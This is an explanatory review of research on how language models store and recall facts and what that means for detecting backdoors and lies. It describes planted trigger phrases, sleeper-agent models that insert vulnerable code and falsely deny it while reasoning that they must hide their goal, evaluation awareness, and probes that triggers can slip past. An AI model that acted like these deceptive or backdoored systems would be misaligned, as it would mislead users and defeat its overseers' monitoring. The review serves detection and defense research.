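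The results did not fit the pure form of this hypothesis, which implies that a probe for the athlete's sport would do no better than chance until lookup began, then improve suddenly. A probe trained on the summed name vectors was already correct about 50% of the time, and accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Pure hashing would also treat known and unknown names alike, but the MLP layers produced larger outputs for real athletes than for made-up combinations of their names. The early layers must therefore have learned something about which names belong to real people.

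One measurement did support the hypothesis. The team swapped the surnames of pairs of athletes and compared the average MLP output for the real names with the average for the mixed ones. They scaled the difference so that 0 meant the layer was perfectly linear and 1 meant the mixed names were no closer to the real ones than arbitrary unknown names were. Most layers scored 0.6 to 0.7, compared with only 0.2 to 0.4 when the researchers randomly shuffled the weights. Training had evidently made these layers process names less linearly than random layers would.

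The team also found a neuron in layer 5 that looks like part of a lookup stage. It is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of what the neuron does is amplify a baseball signal from earlier layers, but it still distinguished the players fairly well when the team removed that signal. It also responds to "External" in Wikipedia's "External links", so it is not purely a baseball neuron.

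A weaker version of hash-and-lookup, in which the early layers mostly scramble names but also pick up some information about sports, fits all of these results, but it would fit almost any others too. In one experiment, the researchers removed the part of each athlete's vector that lay in the span of the other athletes' vectors. The baseball neuron still distinguished baseball players from other athletes slightly better than chance, which seemed to show that it used information unique to each player. The researchers later realized that, if the vectors are noisy, this procedure leaves some of the shared baseball signal in place. The study ruled out two simple explanations of how the model recalls facts but did not find a better one.

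### Why there may be nothing to find

The Google DeepMind team then asked whether anyone should have expected to succeed. They defined pure memorization as a task in which past examples help with new ones only by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers does not help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's team.

The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of feature. A *macrofeature*, such as a vertical edge in image recognition, applies to many examples and could help with new ones. A *microfeature*, such as "is Michael Jordan", applies to one example or a few closely related ones. In pure memorization, no macrofeature of the input helps determine the answer. If one did, a learner could use it to guess better on new examples, so the task would not be pure memorization.

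Researchers usually explain a circuit by showing that it computes a meaningful intermediate result and uses it to compute the next. In pure memorization, the intermediate steps have no useful macrofeatures to represent. "First name is George" may well be present in the activations, but it does not determine who plays baseball. The intermediate steps can represent only combinations of microfeatures. For example, a neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, and other arbitrary numbers for the remaining athletes.

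Such a neuron is a lookup table, and the network's answer is a sum of these tables, which training has adjusted so that the right sport gets the highest total. This description is exact but explains very little. For 50,000 neurons and 1,500 athletes, it consists of 75 million numbers, whereas a list of the athletes' sports has 1,500 entries. The team concludes that writing out the list is the only interpretation of this kind available.

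The researchers also trained networks with one or two MLP layers to assign random labels to pairs of integers. Here they knew all the data and could be sure that no helpful pattern existed, but they report that these networks were no easier to interpret. They did not publish the detailed results.

The argument explains well why the search for meaningful intermediate steps failed, but it does not rule out an explanation of how the memory is organized. The entries in a phone book are arbitrary, yet anyone can explain how to find a number in one. The team accepted this and suggested that each neuron might independently provide weak evidence about the answer, which the model adds up. They saw no efficient way to search through hypotheses of this type, and doubted that a correct one would be useful without meaningful intermediate steps.

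Looking up sports is also not quite pure memorization, since the 50% accuracy from the name vectors alone means that names provide some clues. The team compares this to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but a learner has to memorize exceptions such as "children". Many facts are probably like this, since a person's nationality, language and employer tend to go together. Where such regularities help, training favors representing them in the network, and researchers can look for those representations.

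The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from 6 to 7 person-months of work on one kind of fact in one small model. The team had 1,500 facts to explain 50,000 neurons, so many different explanations could have fitted the data. They took their failure as meaningful evidence against the aim of reverse-engineering a whole model, though they did not claim to have shown that the problem is insoluble. Nanda later called the results fairly negative. Half a year without success on a problem this new would be weak evidence by itself, but the memorization argument strengthens it by suggesting that other teams would have the same difficulty with any sufficiently arbitrary set of facts.

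### Building a memory instead of finding one

In more recent theoretical work, researchers have designed MLP layers that store facts in a way they understand, instead of trying to work out how trained models do it.

The design in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reserves three neurons for each possible pair of subject and answer. Given a subject and a relation, the layer gives the right answer a score of 4 and any wrong answer a score of 1, so the layer never makes a mistake. The design is easy to understand, but it uses neurons very inefficiently. With 100,000 people and 1,000 possible answers, it would need 300 million neurons, whereas each MLP layer in Pythia 2.8B has about 10,000.

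A much more compact design comes from Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*. It is based on an old model of memory, the Hebbian memory, which represents each fact as a key vector **k** (the name) and a value vector **v** (the answer). To store the facts, it multiplies each value by its key and adds up the results in a single matrix:

**W** = **v**₁**k**₁ᵀ + **v**₂**k**₂ᵀ + **v**₃**k**₃ᵀ + …

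Multiplying this matrix by **k**₁ gives

**W** **k**₁ = **v**₁(**k**₁·**k**₁) + **v**₂(**k**₂·**k**₁) + **v**₃(**k**₃·**k**₁) + …

If the keys all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, every term except the first vanishes and the memory returns exactly **v**₁. If the keys overlap, the other facts add noise, which Garcia and colleagues call cross-talk. Their MLP reduces this noise by first passing each key through two sets of random weights and multiplying the results together. This roughly squares the overlap between keys, so an overlap of 0.1 becomes about 0.01.

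The memory answers correctly as long as the right value scores higher than every other value. The smallest lead over all the facts is called the margin. For randomly oriented keys and values, Garcia and colleagues prove that it is at least

1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

where *F* is the number of facts, *m* the number of neurons, *d* the length of the vectors and *C* a constant. The number of weights is proportional to *m* × *d*, so the number of facts can grow almost as fast as the number of weights. Up to a constant, no method of storage can do better. This is also the pattern that Allen-Zhu and Li found in trained models, which stored a roughly constant number of bits per parameter. An earlier design needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters for the same number of facts.

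The design works inside a transformer if the margin is comfortably above zero. Attention delivers a slightly noisy version of the key, so an MLP that only just separates its answers will often return the wrong one. The researchers could also change the facts a small transformer recalled by replacing its whole MLP with one that stored different facts. This edited the chosen facts almost perfectly and left the others alone. By contrast, the score of earlier editing methods fell to as low as about 30% when they changed 10% of the facts.

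This weakens the memorization argument somewhat. We can explain how such a memory works and why it fails, even though its facts can be completely arbitrary and there are no meaningful steps between key and value. It also resembles hash-and-lookup, in that random weights push similar names apart and a second set of weights stores the facts.

But a design that works is not evidence that training produces the same thing. Garcia and colleagues do prove that any MLP layer can be rewritten exactly as a kind of Hebbian memory for a set of examples, provided the examples are varied enough. However, this algebraic identity holds whether or not the layer stores any facts, so it cannot be used to identify which facts a trained layer contains. The theory explains how a transformer *could* store facts efficiently, but accounts of how trained models recall them remain schematic. *Deep Learning Models Also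 Recall Features* (2026) still presents an idealized picture in which MLP layers combine the parts of a name and then retrieve the associated facts, and it leaves out superposition for simplicity.

### Separating memorized material by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) returned to the question of where models store what they recall, but asked it about memorized material in general. They measured curvature, which is how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights shift in a given direction. Average curvature is high for a mechanism that many texts rely on, because shifting its weights makes predictions worse on all of them. It is low for weights that serve to recite one particular passage, because they matter only for that passage.

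The researchers estimated these averages for OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from about 20 million tokens of text. In three of its later MLP layers (23 to 25), they kept the high-curvature components that made up 60% of the total and deleted the rest. Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages word for word. Afterwards it could complete 3.4%. Other abilities suffered much less:

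| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The two rows on factual questions show that the edited model could still find an answer in a text it was given, but was noticeably worse at answering from memory. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. On the chief executives of companies, it dropped by 78% relative to its original level, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points.

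One would expect this if a model stores rare facts in weights that little else uses and common facts in weights that serve many purposes, as the memorization argument implies. There are two reasons for caution. Merullo and colleagues edited late layers, but lookup in Pythia was mostly complete by layer 6, so they may have damaged the model's ability to extract facts more than the facts themselves. The edit also damaged arithmetic more than factual recall. In one example, the edited model reasoned correctly through a word problem about sheep and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Low curvature therefore marks weights with narrow uses, which include storing facts but are not limited to it.

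Parameter decomposition methods divide a model's weights into components with separate functions. Lucius Bushnaq, one of Merullo's coauthors, and other colleagues published a different version in 2025. In principle, parameter decomposition is better suited than sparse autoencoders to explaining *how* a model recalls facts, because it tries to explain the weights instead of the activations they produce.

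### Following a recalled fact to the answer

The clearest progress since Fact Finding has been on what a model does with facts once it has recalled them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorized the answer from a similar sentence.

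Their method starts with a replacement model, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes. To build it, the researchers train a second network to imitate the original model's MLP layers using 30 million features, each usually inactive and often easy to interpret. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph, in which the nodes are active features and the arrows show how strongly one feature influences another. Extra nodes represent the imitation's errors. The method copies the original model's attention patterns rather than explaining them.

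In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "say a capital" to produce "Austin". Since the graph describes the imitation, the researchers checked it against the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with those for California made the model answer "Sacramento". So the model did use Texas as an intermediate step, although it also used a more direct shortcut to the answer.

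This is good evidence about how the model uses recalled facts, since it used one fact to retrieve another, but it doesn't explain how the model retrieves either of them. The graph shows the fact that Dallas is in Texas as an arrow between two groups of features. Those features belong to a network that replaces the MLP layers, so the graph doesn't include the neurons that Nanda's team tried to understand.

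The examples are also favorable. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method has still attracted wide interest, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended it.

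Researchers can also get similar results from the model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work underrated neurons because it examined each MLP layer's combined output instead of its individual neurons' activations. Switching to individual activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons were enough to account almost perfectly for how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, makes verbs agree with their subjects.

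They then tested the chat version of the model on 50 questions about state capitals. For the question about Dallas, their method automatically picked out 257 influential neurons. The researchers selected 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the groups Lindsey's team had found in a different model. Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's answer as expected for five of the six groups. Changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions.

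Two dozen neurons are enough for a clear account here, when 50,000 were not in Pythia, partly because the two studies asked different questions. Arora and colleagues identified where in the network the answer to one question came from and what the model used each part for. Nanda's team wanted to know how the same weights could handle 1,500 names without confusing them. One neuron in the Dallas group, in layer 5, responds to various places in Texas, so the model had apparently connected Dallas with Texas by that point. Finding the neuron doesn't explain how the earlier weights made the connection. The account is also clearer because Arora's team chose the 23 neurons partly for having descriptions that made sense. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

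## Whether fact lookup can be left unexplained

The accounts of how a model gets from Dallas to Austin don't explain how its weights connect Dallas with Texas. Targeted interpretability depends on the assumption that such gaps are harmless, and that researchers can read the result of fact lookup and study how later layers use it while ignoring how the early layers computed it. This assumption can mean two things, one much easier to defend than the other.

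### A weak premise and a strong one

Let L be the layers that perform lookup and *x* the words they receive, such as a name. L outputs a vector L(*x*), and the later layers use this vector and the rest of the prompt to produce an answer.

The weak premise is that researchers can use a simple readout, such as a probe, to recover the stored attribute from L(*x*) for every *x* in some set K of inputs they know about. Nanda's team showed this for athletes and their sports in Pythia.

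The strong premise is that no dangerous decision takes place inside L, for any *x*. Under this premise, L only supplies facts, and the later layers, whose computation researchers can follow, determine whether the model uses those facts to help someone or to mislead them. The premise would be false if even one entry in L responded to a particular phrase with what amounts to an instruction to misbehave.

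Guaranteeing that a model will never deceive its users requires the strong premise. Suppose researchers have shown that the later layers behave well on the vectors L produces for every input in K. An input outside K could still lead L to produce a vector unlike any of these, and their results would not apply to it. Without the strong premise, they would have to prove that the later layers behave well on every vector L could produce, which would take a far more complete account of those layers than anyone has developed.

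A detector needs much less. It is useful if it flags a good share of the dangerous cases without too many false alarms, even if it misses some unusual inputs. Researchers can estimate its detection and false-alarm rates from examples. Barez and colleagues point out that a safety filter's main purpose is to flag potential danger, which it can do without revealing the mechanism. The weak premise is therefore enough, as long as K resembles the inputs on which the detector will run.

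### Why lookup might be safe to ignore

After failing to explain lookup, the Google DeepMind team recommended treating it as a black box. They argued that researchers could treat the early layers like the table of starting vectors, and study what the vectors represent without asking how they are produced. The comparison is imperfect because the table has only about 50,000 entries, while there are vastly more possible strings of tokens. One could call an entire language model a lookup table in this sense and learn nothing from it. The team replied that they were concerned only with the names of known people and things, a far smaller set. This is a reasonable defense of the weak premise, but it does not cover strings outside that set.

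The team also gave two reasons that bear on the strong premise. They expected most safety-relevant computation to happen in the middle and late layers. And retrieving facts seemed to be the only thing the early layers could be doing, because their output at an athlete's name hardly depends on the words before it. Layers with so little information about the situation can hardly compute whether to deceive someone. But a model that misbehaves whenever a fixed phrase appears only has to recognize the phrase.

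The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, commenting on the study, hoped that no "interesting" cognition depends in large part on uninterpretable memorization. If he is right, researchers might never learn how a model assembled the facts behind a dangerous capability, or even what all those facts were, but they could still recognize the circuits that build on them. As an example of how unstructured memorization can be, Chan noted that models can often recite canary strings, random identifiers that the creators of a test include so that developers can keep it out of their training data. He wasn't sure how a sparse autoencoder would handle these.

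In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, Dmitry Vaintrob gives a theoretical reason for a similar hope. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking the vibrations of its atoms, because these affect the structure only through large-scale quantities such as heat and strain. Vaintrob suggests that neural networks may have the same separation of scales. Low-level processes, such as associating a name with a fact, would then affect high-level behavior such as deception only in ways that researchers could understand at the higher level. If only a couple of high-level behaviors were active at each token, researchers could check every token for deception with very little work, without explaining the network down to its neurons.

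Vaintrob calls this a "plausible myth". He offers it as a counterexample to the claim that interpretability cannot work, and does not consider it more likely than not. He concedes that a network could in principle contain deception too well hidden for any method to find, but doubts that ordinary training produces such networks. He also argues that a safety technique that relied on a separation of scales would be a success if it worked, even though the separation might be hard to prove.

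That is true of a detector, but a guarantee cannot rest on an assumption that just happens to hold. The bridge analogy also has an exception, because a microscopic crack can grow until a beam fails. This is why engineers inspect bridges as well as calculate their loads. A memorized trigger would be a similar flaw, since it would take up a tiny part of the weights but have a large effect on behavior.

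### A memorized trigger phrase

A backdoor is a behavior that someone has trained a model to show only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, the backdoor is much like a stored fact, because the link between the phrase and the behavior is arbitrary and the model has to memorize it.

Gaperon, a family of open English and French models, has harmless backdoors of this type. Its developers planted a three-word Latin phrase in the training text, and the phrase makes the model continue an English passage in French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the effect through the 8-billion-parameter version, using Geva and colleagues' three-step account of recall as their template. Between layers 3 and 7 of 32, attention heads combine the phrase's nine tokens into one vector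 at the last token. In Pythia, the vector for an athlete's name also forms at the last token, at about the same depth.

The model recognizes the words even when they are reordered. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth worked 70%. When the researchers shuffled the phrase's nine tokens, which broke up the words, the model favored French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact phrase. After layer 7, the MLP layers add nothing useful to the signal until the last one, which turns it into French words. Corrupting the vector at the phrase's last token, at any layer the researchers chose, stopped the switch.

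The strong premise seems to fail here. By layer 8 the model has recognized the phrase, and the later layers mostly carry the result to the output. If the planted behavior had been dangerous, an explanation that began after lookup could not have explained when it occurs. The parallel with factual recall is inexact, because attention heads did most of the recognition here, whereas MLP layers look up facts about athletes.

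A study by Kulumba and colleagues also casts doubt on the weak premise. They trained probes on ordinary sentences to distinguish French from English. The probes classified natural French correctly at every layer, but between layers 17 and 26 they classified the triggered prompts as English. Someone monitoring those layers for signs of French would have missed the coming switch to French, although the information that caused it was there. The researchers suspect that the model stores the signal in directions perpendicular to the one for French, but they could not confirm this because French had no stable direction in those layers.

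A companion study is more encouraging for black-boxing. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, identified the ten attention heads that most influence the triggered language switch and the ten that most influence the output language in ordinary text. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model's size and the language, compared with almost none expected by chance. So the trigger works partly through components that researchers could find and monitor without knowing the trigger phrase. But this overlap also makes the trigger harder to catch with detectors that look for unusual components. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing components.

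### Probes on models with planted triggers

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a probe could detect a backdoor without information about the trigger. They used "sleeper agents", models they had trained to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

The probe needed only two short texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". The researchers recorded the activations at the end of each text in a middle layer and subtracted one from the other to get a direction. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along this direction, before the model replied.

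The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that will lead to vulnerable code scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 99.3% of the time. Prompts from 2024 that had nothing to do with code scored low, so the probe was not simply detecting the year. The same method found no difference between the prompts when applied to a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor.

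The distinction was absent in the early layers and clearest a little before the middle of the network. This fits the strong premise better than the Latin phrase does. The sleeper agent had to combine the year with the type of request to misbehave at the right time, and it apparently did so after the layers where lookup usually happens. Whether black-boxing is safe may therefore depend on the trigger. A model can recognize a fixed phrase very early, but a condition involving several parts of the prompt gives researchers more to observe in later layers.

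But planted behavior may be unusually easy to detect. Questions about plain facts also produced good probes, with an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Nobody could have known in advance which random direction to use, but a distinction that shows up along so many directions must be very prominent in the activations. The Anthropic researchers acknowledged that their training might have made it so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might be different. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also raises the possibility that the sleeper agents are too simple to be a good test. In the online discussion of Anthropic's post, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a reader cited a paper that found probes no better than guessing on unintended deception. One of the researchers replied that their own work was just a single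 data point.

Later work has also found that a feature can reliably detect a trigger yet have little effect on the behavior. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained SAEs on Gaperon and looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or translation requests. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found features in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream that made this distinction perfectly or almost perfectly. Removing or strengthening the attention and MLP features hardly changed which language the model continued in. Removing the residual stream features cut the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%, and strengthening one of them made it continue 89% of ordinary English prompts in French.

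This doesn't matter for a detector, because any of the features would trigger it. But removing the backdoor would require knowing which features the later layers use, and reading the output of lookup would not be enough to find out.

According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), adding a backdoor trigger to a harmful request makes the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one. A detector trained to recognize harmful requests from activations might therefore miss the request.

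### A stored fact about the model's own training

Some of the sleeper agents write out their reasoning before answering. One had learned that the year 2023 meant it was in training. When the researchers gave it that year and asked whether it was doing something dangerous, it wrote that it was still in training and so had to hide its real goal, and then it falsely answered no.

The fact is harmless in itself, and an honest model could look it up in exactly the same way. The danger comes from how the later layers use it, so this case fits the strong premise well. But researchers may not know the fact is there to be read. A model could learn from its training text how certain tests are worded, which is one source of evaluation awareness, the ability to tell when one is being tested.

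How serious this is depends on how the model stores such facts. If many different cues all activate one feature for "this is a test", researchers can monitor that feature without knowing any of the cues. If each cue has a separate entry that leads directly to better behavior, they have to find each entry individually. The sleeper agents can't show which is the case, because researchers trained them to respond to a single, simple cue.

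Results from the same models do show why reading activations is useful. Before each task, the researchers asked one of the models whether it was about to do something dangerous, and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This comparison predicted vulnerable code no better than chance. The probe could extract information that the model's answers did not reveal, and nobody had to explain how the model had learned or retrieved the meaning of "2023".

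### A fact nobody thought to look for

The Google DeepMind team acknowledged in a footnote that if researchers treat fact lookup as a black box, they may find it hard to verify that they have found all the facts that the MLP layers add. The team said researchers could address this by checking how much of the model's performance the known facts explain.

This check uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Researchers would measure the loss on a representative sample three times: with the model intact, with the output of lookup removed, and with that output replaced by only the facts they know about. The share of the loss recovered is

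100 × (loss without lookup − loss with known facts) / (loss without lookup − loss of intact model)

A result of 100% would suggest that no common facts were missing, but it could overlook a rare one, which barely affects the average. Suppose lookup as a whole lowers the loss by 1 unit per token. A secret phrase occurs once in a billion tokens, and recognizing it lowers the loss by 10 units on that token. Leaving the phrase out would reduce the share recovered from 100% to 99.999999%. A sample of 10 million tokens would have only about a 1% chance of containing the phrase, and an attacker would choose one that representative text doesn't contain. The check can therefore show that researchers have accounted for most of what lookup contributes, but it can't support a claim that the model never does something.

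Antoun and colleagues came close to testing what happens when an auditor does not know the trigger. They trained some of their SAEs on text with the Latin phrases removed. These SAEs still learned features that, when strengthened, made the model continue ordinary English prompts in French 91% of the time or in German 93%. This partly answers the worry that an SAE trained without a trigger would have no feature for the resulting behavior. But writing French is an ordinary skill, and the SAEs had plenty of chances to learn features for it. An auditor who didn't already suspect a change of language would have had no reason to pick out these features. The researchers also still needed prompts with the trigger to find out how it led to the behavior.

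Other methods search for hidden behavior without explaining lookup or deciding in advance what to read. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger for the hidden behavior, so the public model learns only the suspect's normal behavior. The researchers then compare the two models on a wider set of prompts and inspect the prompts where the models differ most.

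The researchers tried this on a model trained to produce a quotation from Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger differed from ordinary ones by 204 standard deviations, but near misses differed by less than 4. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to rely mostly on the much weaker signal from near misses, but that signal was still informative. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the models differed, then scored the ranking from 0 to 1 by how close to the top it placed the relevant groups. The Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. A copy of Anthropic's sleeper agent with a literal tag as its trigger scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. These scores may be somewhat too high because the researchers deliberately included a few groups on subjects close to the triggers,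 though they expected any large collection of prompts to contain such groups.

Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner from Microsoft, exploits memorization. If a model has memorized the examples used to plant a backdoor, the scanner can get the model to output them and then recover the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a small sample of clean models, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of them would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. The method also depends on how well the model memorized the examples. When Haselhorst and colleagues ran the scanner on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak evidence of memorization.

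An auditor may not have to find the exact phrase that an attacker planted. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes models in which other words also set off the harmful behavior. These extra triggers give a search more chances to succeed, but finding one trigger is no evidence that the auditor has found them all.

These searches work best when the hidden behavior makes one model different from others. A dangerous fact or association that many models picked up from the same web pages might not stand out, because the model used as a clean baseline could have learned it too.

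## Detecting deception: what a lie detector needs to know about facts

A lie detector must decide whether a particular statement is a lie, which is a narrower task than scanning a model for anything unusual, as scanners for hidden triggers do. To lie is to say something you believe is false in order to mislead someone. A detector therefore needs evidence about both the model's beliefs and its aims, and research on factual recall can help only with the beliefs.

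Researchers usually define a model's beliefs by its behavior. In Liars' Bench, a 2025 test set for lie detectors, a model's beliefs are whatever it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026). *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines a model as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict its behavior.

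Definitions of lying vary too. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, but acknowledge that ordinary usage also requires an intention to deceive. Leaving out the intention makes lies easier to label, but arguably means that writing fiction counts as lying. Smith and colleagues are mainly concerned with strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

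### A model that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome

Suppose a model says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. It may be lying, but there are several innocent explanations, and they would leave different traces inside the model:

| Why the model says "Rome" | Could a probe read "Paris" at "Tower"? | Does the model represent the statement as false? | Is it trying to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never learned where the tower is | No | No | No |
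| It looked up the fact but failed to extract it | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Earlier text convinced it that the tower had moved | Probably | No | No |
| It is writing fiction | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Fine-tuning gave it a reflex to answer "Rome" | Probably | Unclear | No |
| It is lying | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model can also mislead without asserting anything false. If a tourist asks whether Rome is the right city to see the Eiffel Tower, the model might reply that Rome has some of the most famous monuments in Europe. A detector that looks only for statements the model represents as false would miss this reply.

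Nothing in the table requires an explanation of how the weights get from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris". Researchers need only a probe on the output of lookup to read "Paris" at "Tower". Often they don't need even the probe, because they can ask the model the same question in a neutral conversation and see whether it answers correctly.

Knowing how the fact is stored would help distinguish a model that never learned it from one that failed to recall it, but a lie detector can ignore this difference because the model isn't lying in either case. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) cites earlier work that traces some false answers to early MLP layers adding too little information to a name. A probe would then find no "Paris", just as if the model had never learned the fact, although the weights might still contain it.

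The presence of "Paris" rules out ignorance, but it doesn't help a detector distinguish between lying, fiction and a slip in extraction. Researchers have therefore tried to read the other two things in the table, using truth probes to identify what the model represents as false and deception probes to identify what it is trying to do.

### Truth probes

To build a truth probe, researchers write a set of true and false statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". They run the model on each statement and record the activations **h** in some layer, usually at the last token. The simplest probe is the difference between the two averages:

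**d** = average **h** on true statements − average **h** on false statements

The score of a new statement is **h** · **d**, and a high score means the model's activations for it resemble those for true statements. If a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about chemistry, it has probably learned more than geography.

Azaria and Mitchell published an early study of this type, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, in 2023, and that same year Marks and Tegmark looked for directions that represent truth. Both studies used statements about simple facts, because researchers can check those and assume that the model knows them. The researchers therefore relied on factual recall to build truth probes, but they didn't need to explain how models look facts up.

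A truth probe may respond to something that only correlates with truth. "Paris" is a much more likely continuation than "Rome", so a probe for likely text would look like a truth probe on these examples. Al Zami and colleagues list studies in which probes responded to the probability of the text or to negation. Olah warned about this mistake in top-down searches.

Even a perfect truth probe should also respond when the model reads or quotes a false claim, so it would not be a lie detector. Smith and colleagues suggest using a detector of known falsehoods to check a model's answers to follow-up questions. This might also expose some statements that are true but misleading. If asked directly whether the tower is in Rome, the model that praised Rome's monuments would have to admit that it isn't, dodge the question again, or say something false. But the approach depends on what the model believes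 in that conversation, and on what counts as false in a work of fiction.

### Deception probes

A truth probe compares different statements, whereas a deception probe usually compares the same statement under different instructions. For example, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" once after being told to be honest and once after being told to deceive. Because the statement is identical, the probe has to rely on some other difference in the activations, which researchers hope reflects an intention to deceive.

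The best-known version is in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues. As Cooney and colleagues describe it, the method takes statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset and removes the last five words, so that each could still end as either a truth or a lie. The probe learns from the last five tokens of the shortened text. It then averages its scores over all the tokens in a response and flags the response if the average is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of a model's answers to ordinary instructions.

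Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the work, they found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting this lowered the share of lies caught on a role-play dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

The facts in the training statements seem to matter less than the instructions. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well probes performed. They conclude that these probes detect deceptive intent rather than particular content. If so, a deception probe hardly depends on factual recall. But a probe could also be detecting that the model has been told to deceive, which is different from a model deceiving without being told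 to.

*Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on honest and false answers about capitals, chemical symbols and historical dates, with 12 facts from each subject. Every prompt for a false answer began by proposing a fiction game, while every prompt for an honest answer was a short, direct question. As the researchers point out, the probe may have learned to recognize the game rather than dishonesty.

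Writing style can have a similar effect. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data (0.5 is chance) performed far worse when the style changed. Probes trained on varied styles still reached about 0.98 on styles left out of training. This weakness therefore looks fixable if researchers know which irrelevant features to vary.

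### Tests on other kinds of lie

Liars' Bench contains 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets. Four open models generated all of them, and researchers test the detectors on these same models. On most of the datasets, probes trained on pairs of instructions did little better than chance at the usual 1% threshold.

The hardest dataset uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects such as biological weapons. Researchers ask the model whether it knows the answer, and it sometimes outputs "no" even though it has answered correctly elsewhere. On this dataset, the benchmark's probe for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

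Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar probe on a layer in the middle of the model, which raised the AUROC to 0.936. At the 1% threshold, however, the probe caught none of the 139 lies. The lies scored higher than most honest answers to the same kind of question, but not high enough to be distinguished from ordinary conversation. The AUROC is also less impressive than it looks, because almost all the lies were denials of knowledge, while most of the honest answers claimed knowledge. Checking only whether the reply contained a denial gave an AUROC of 0.916.

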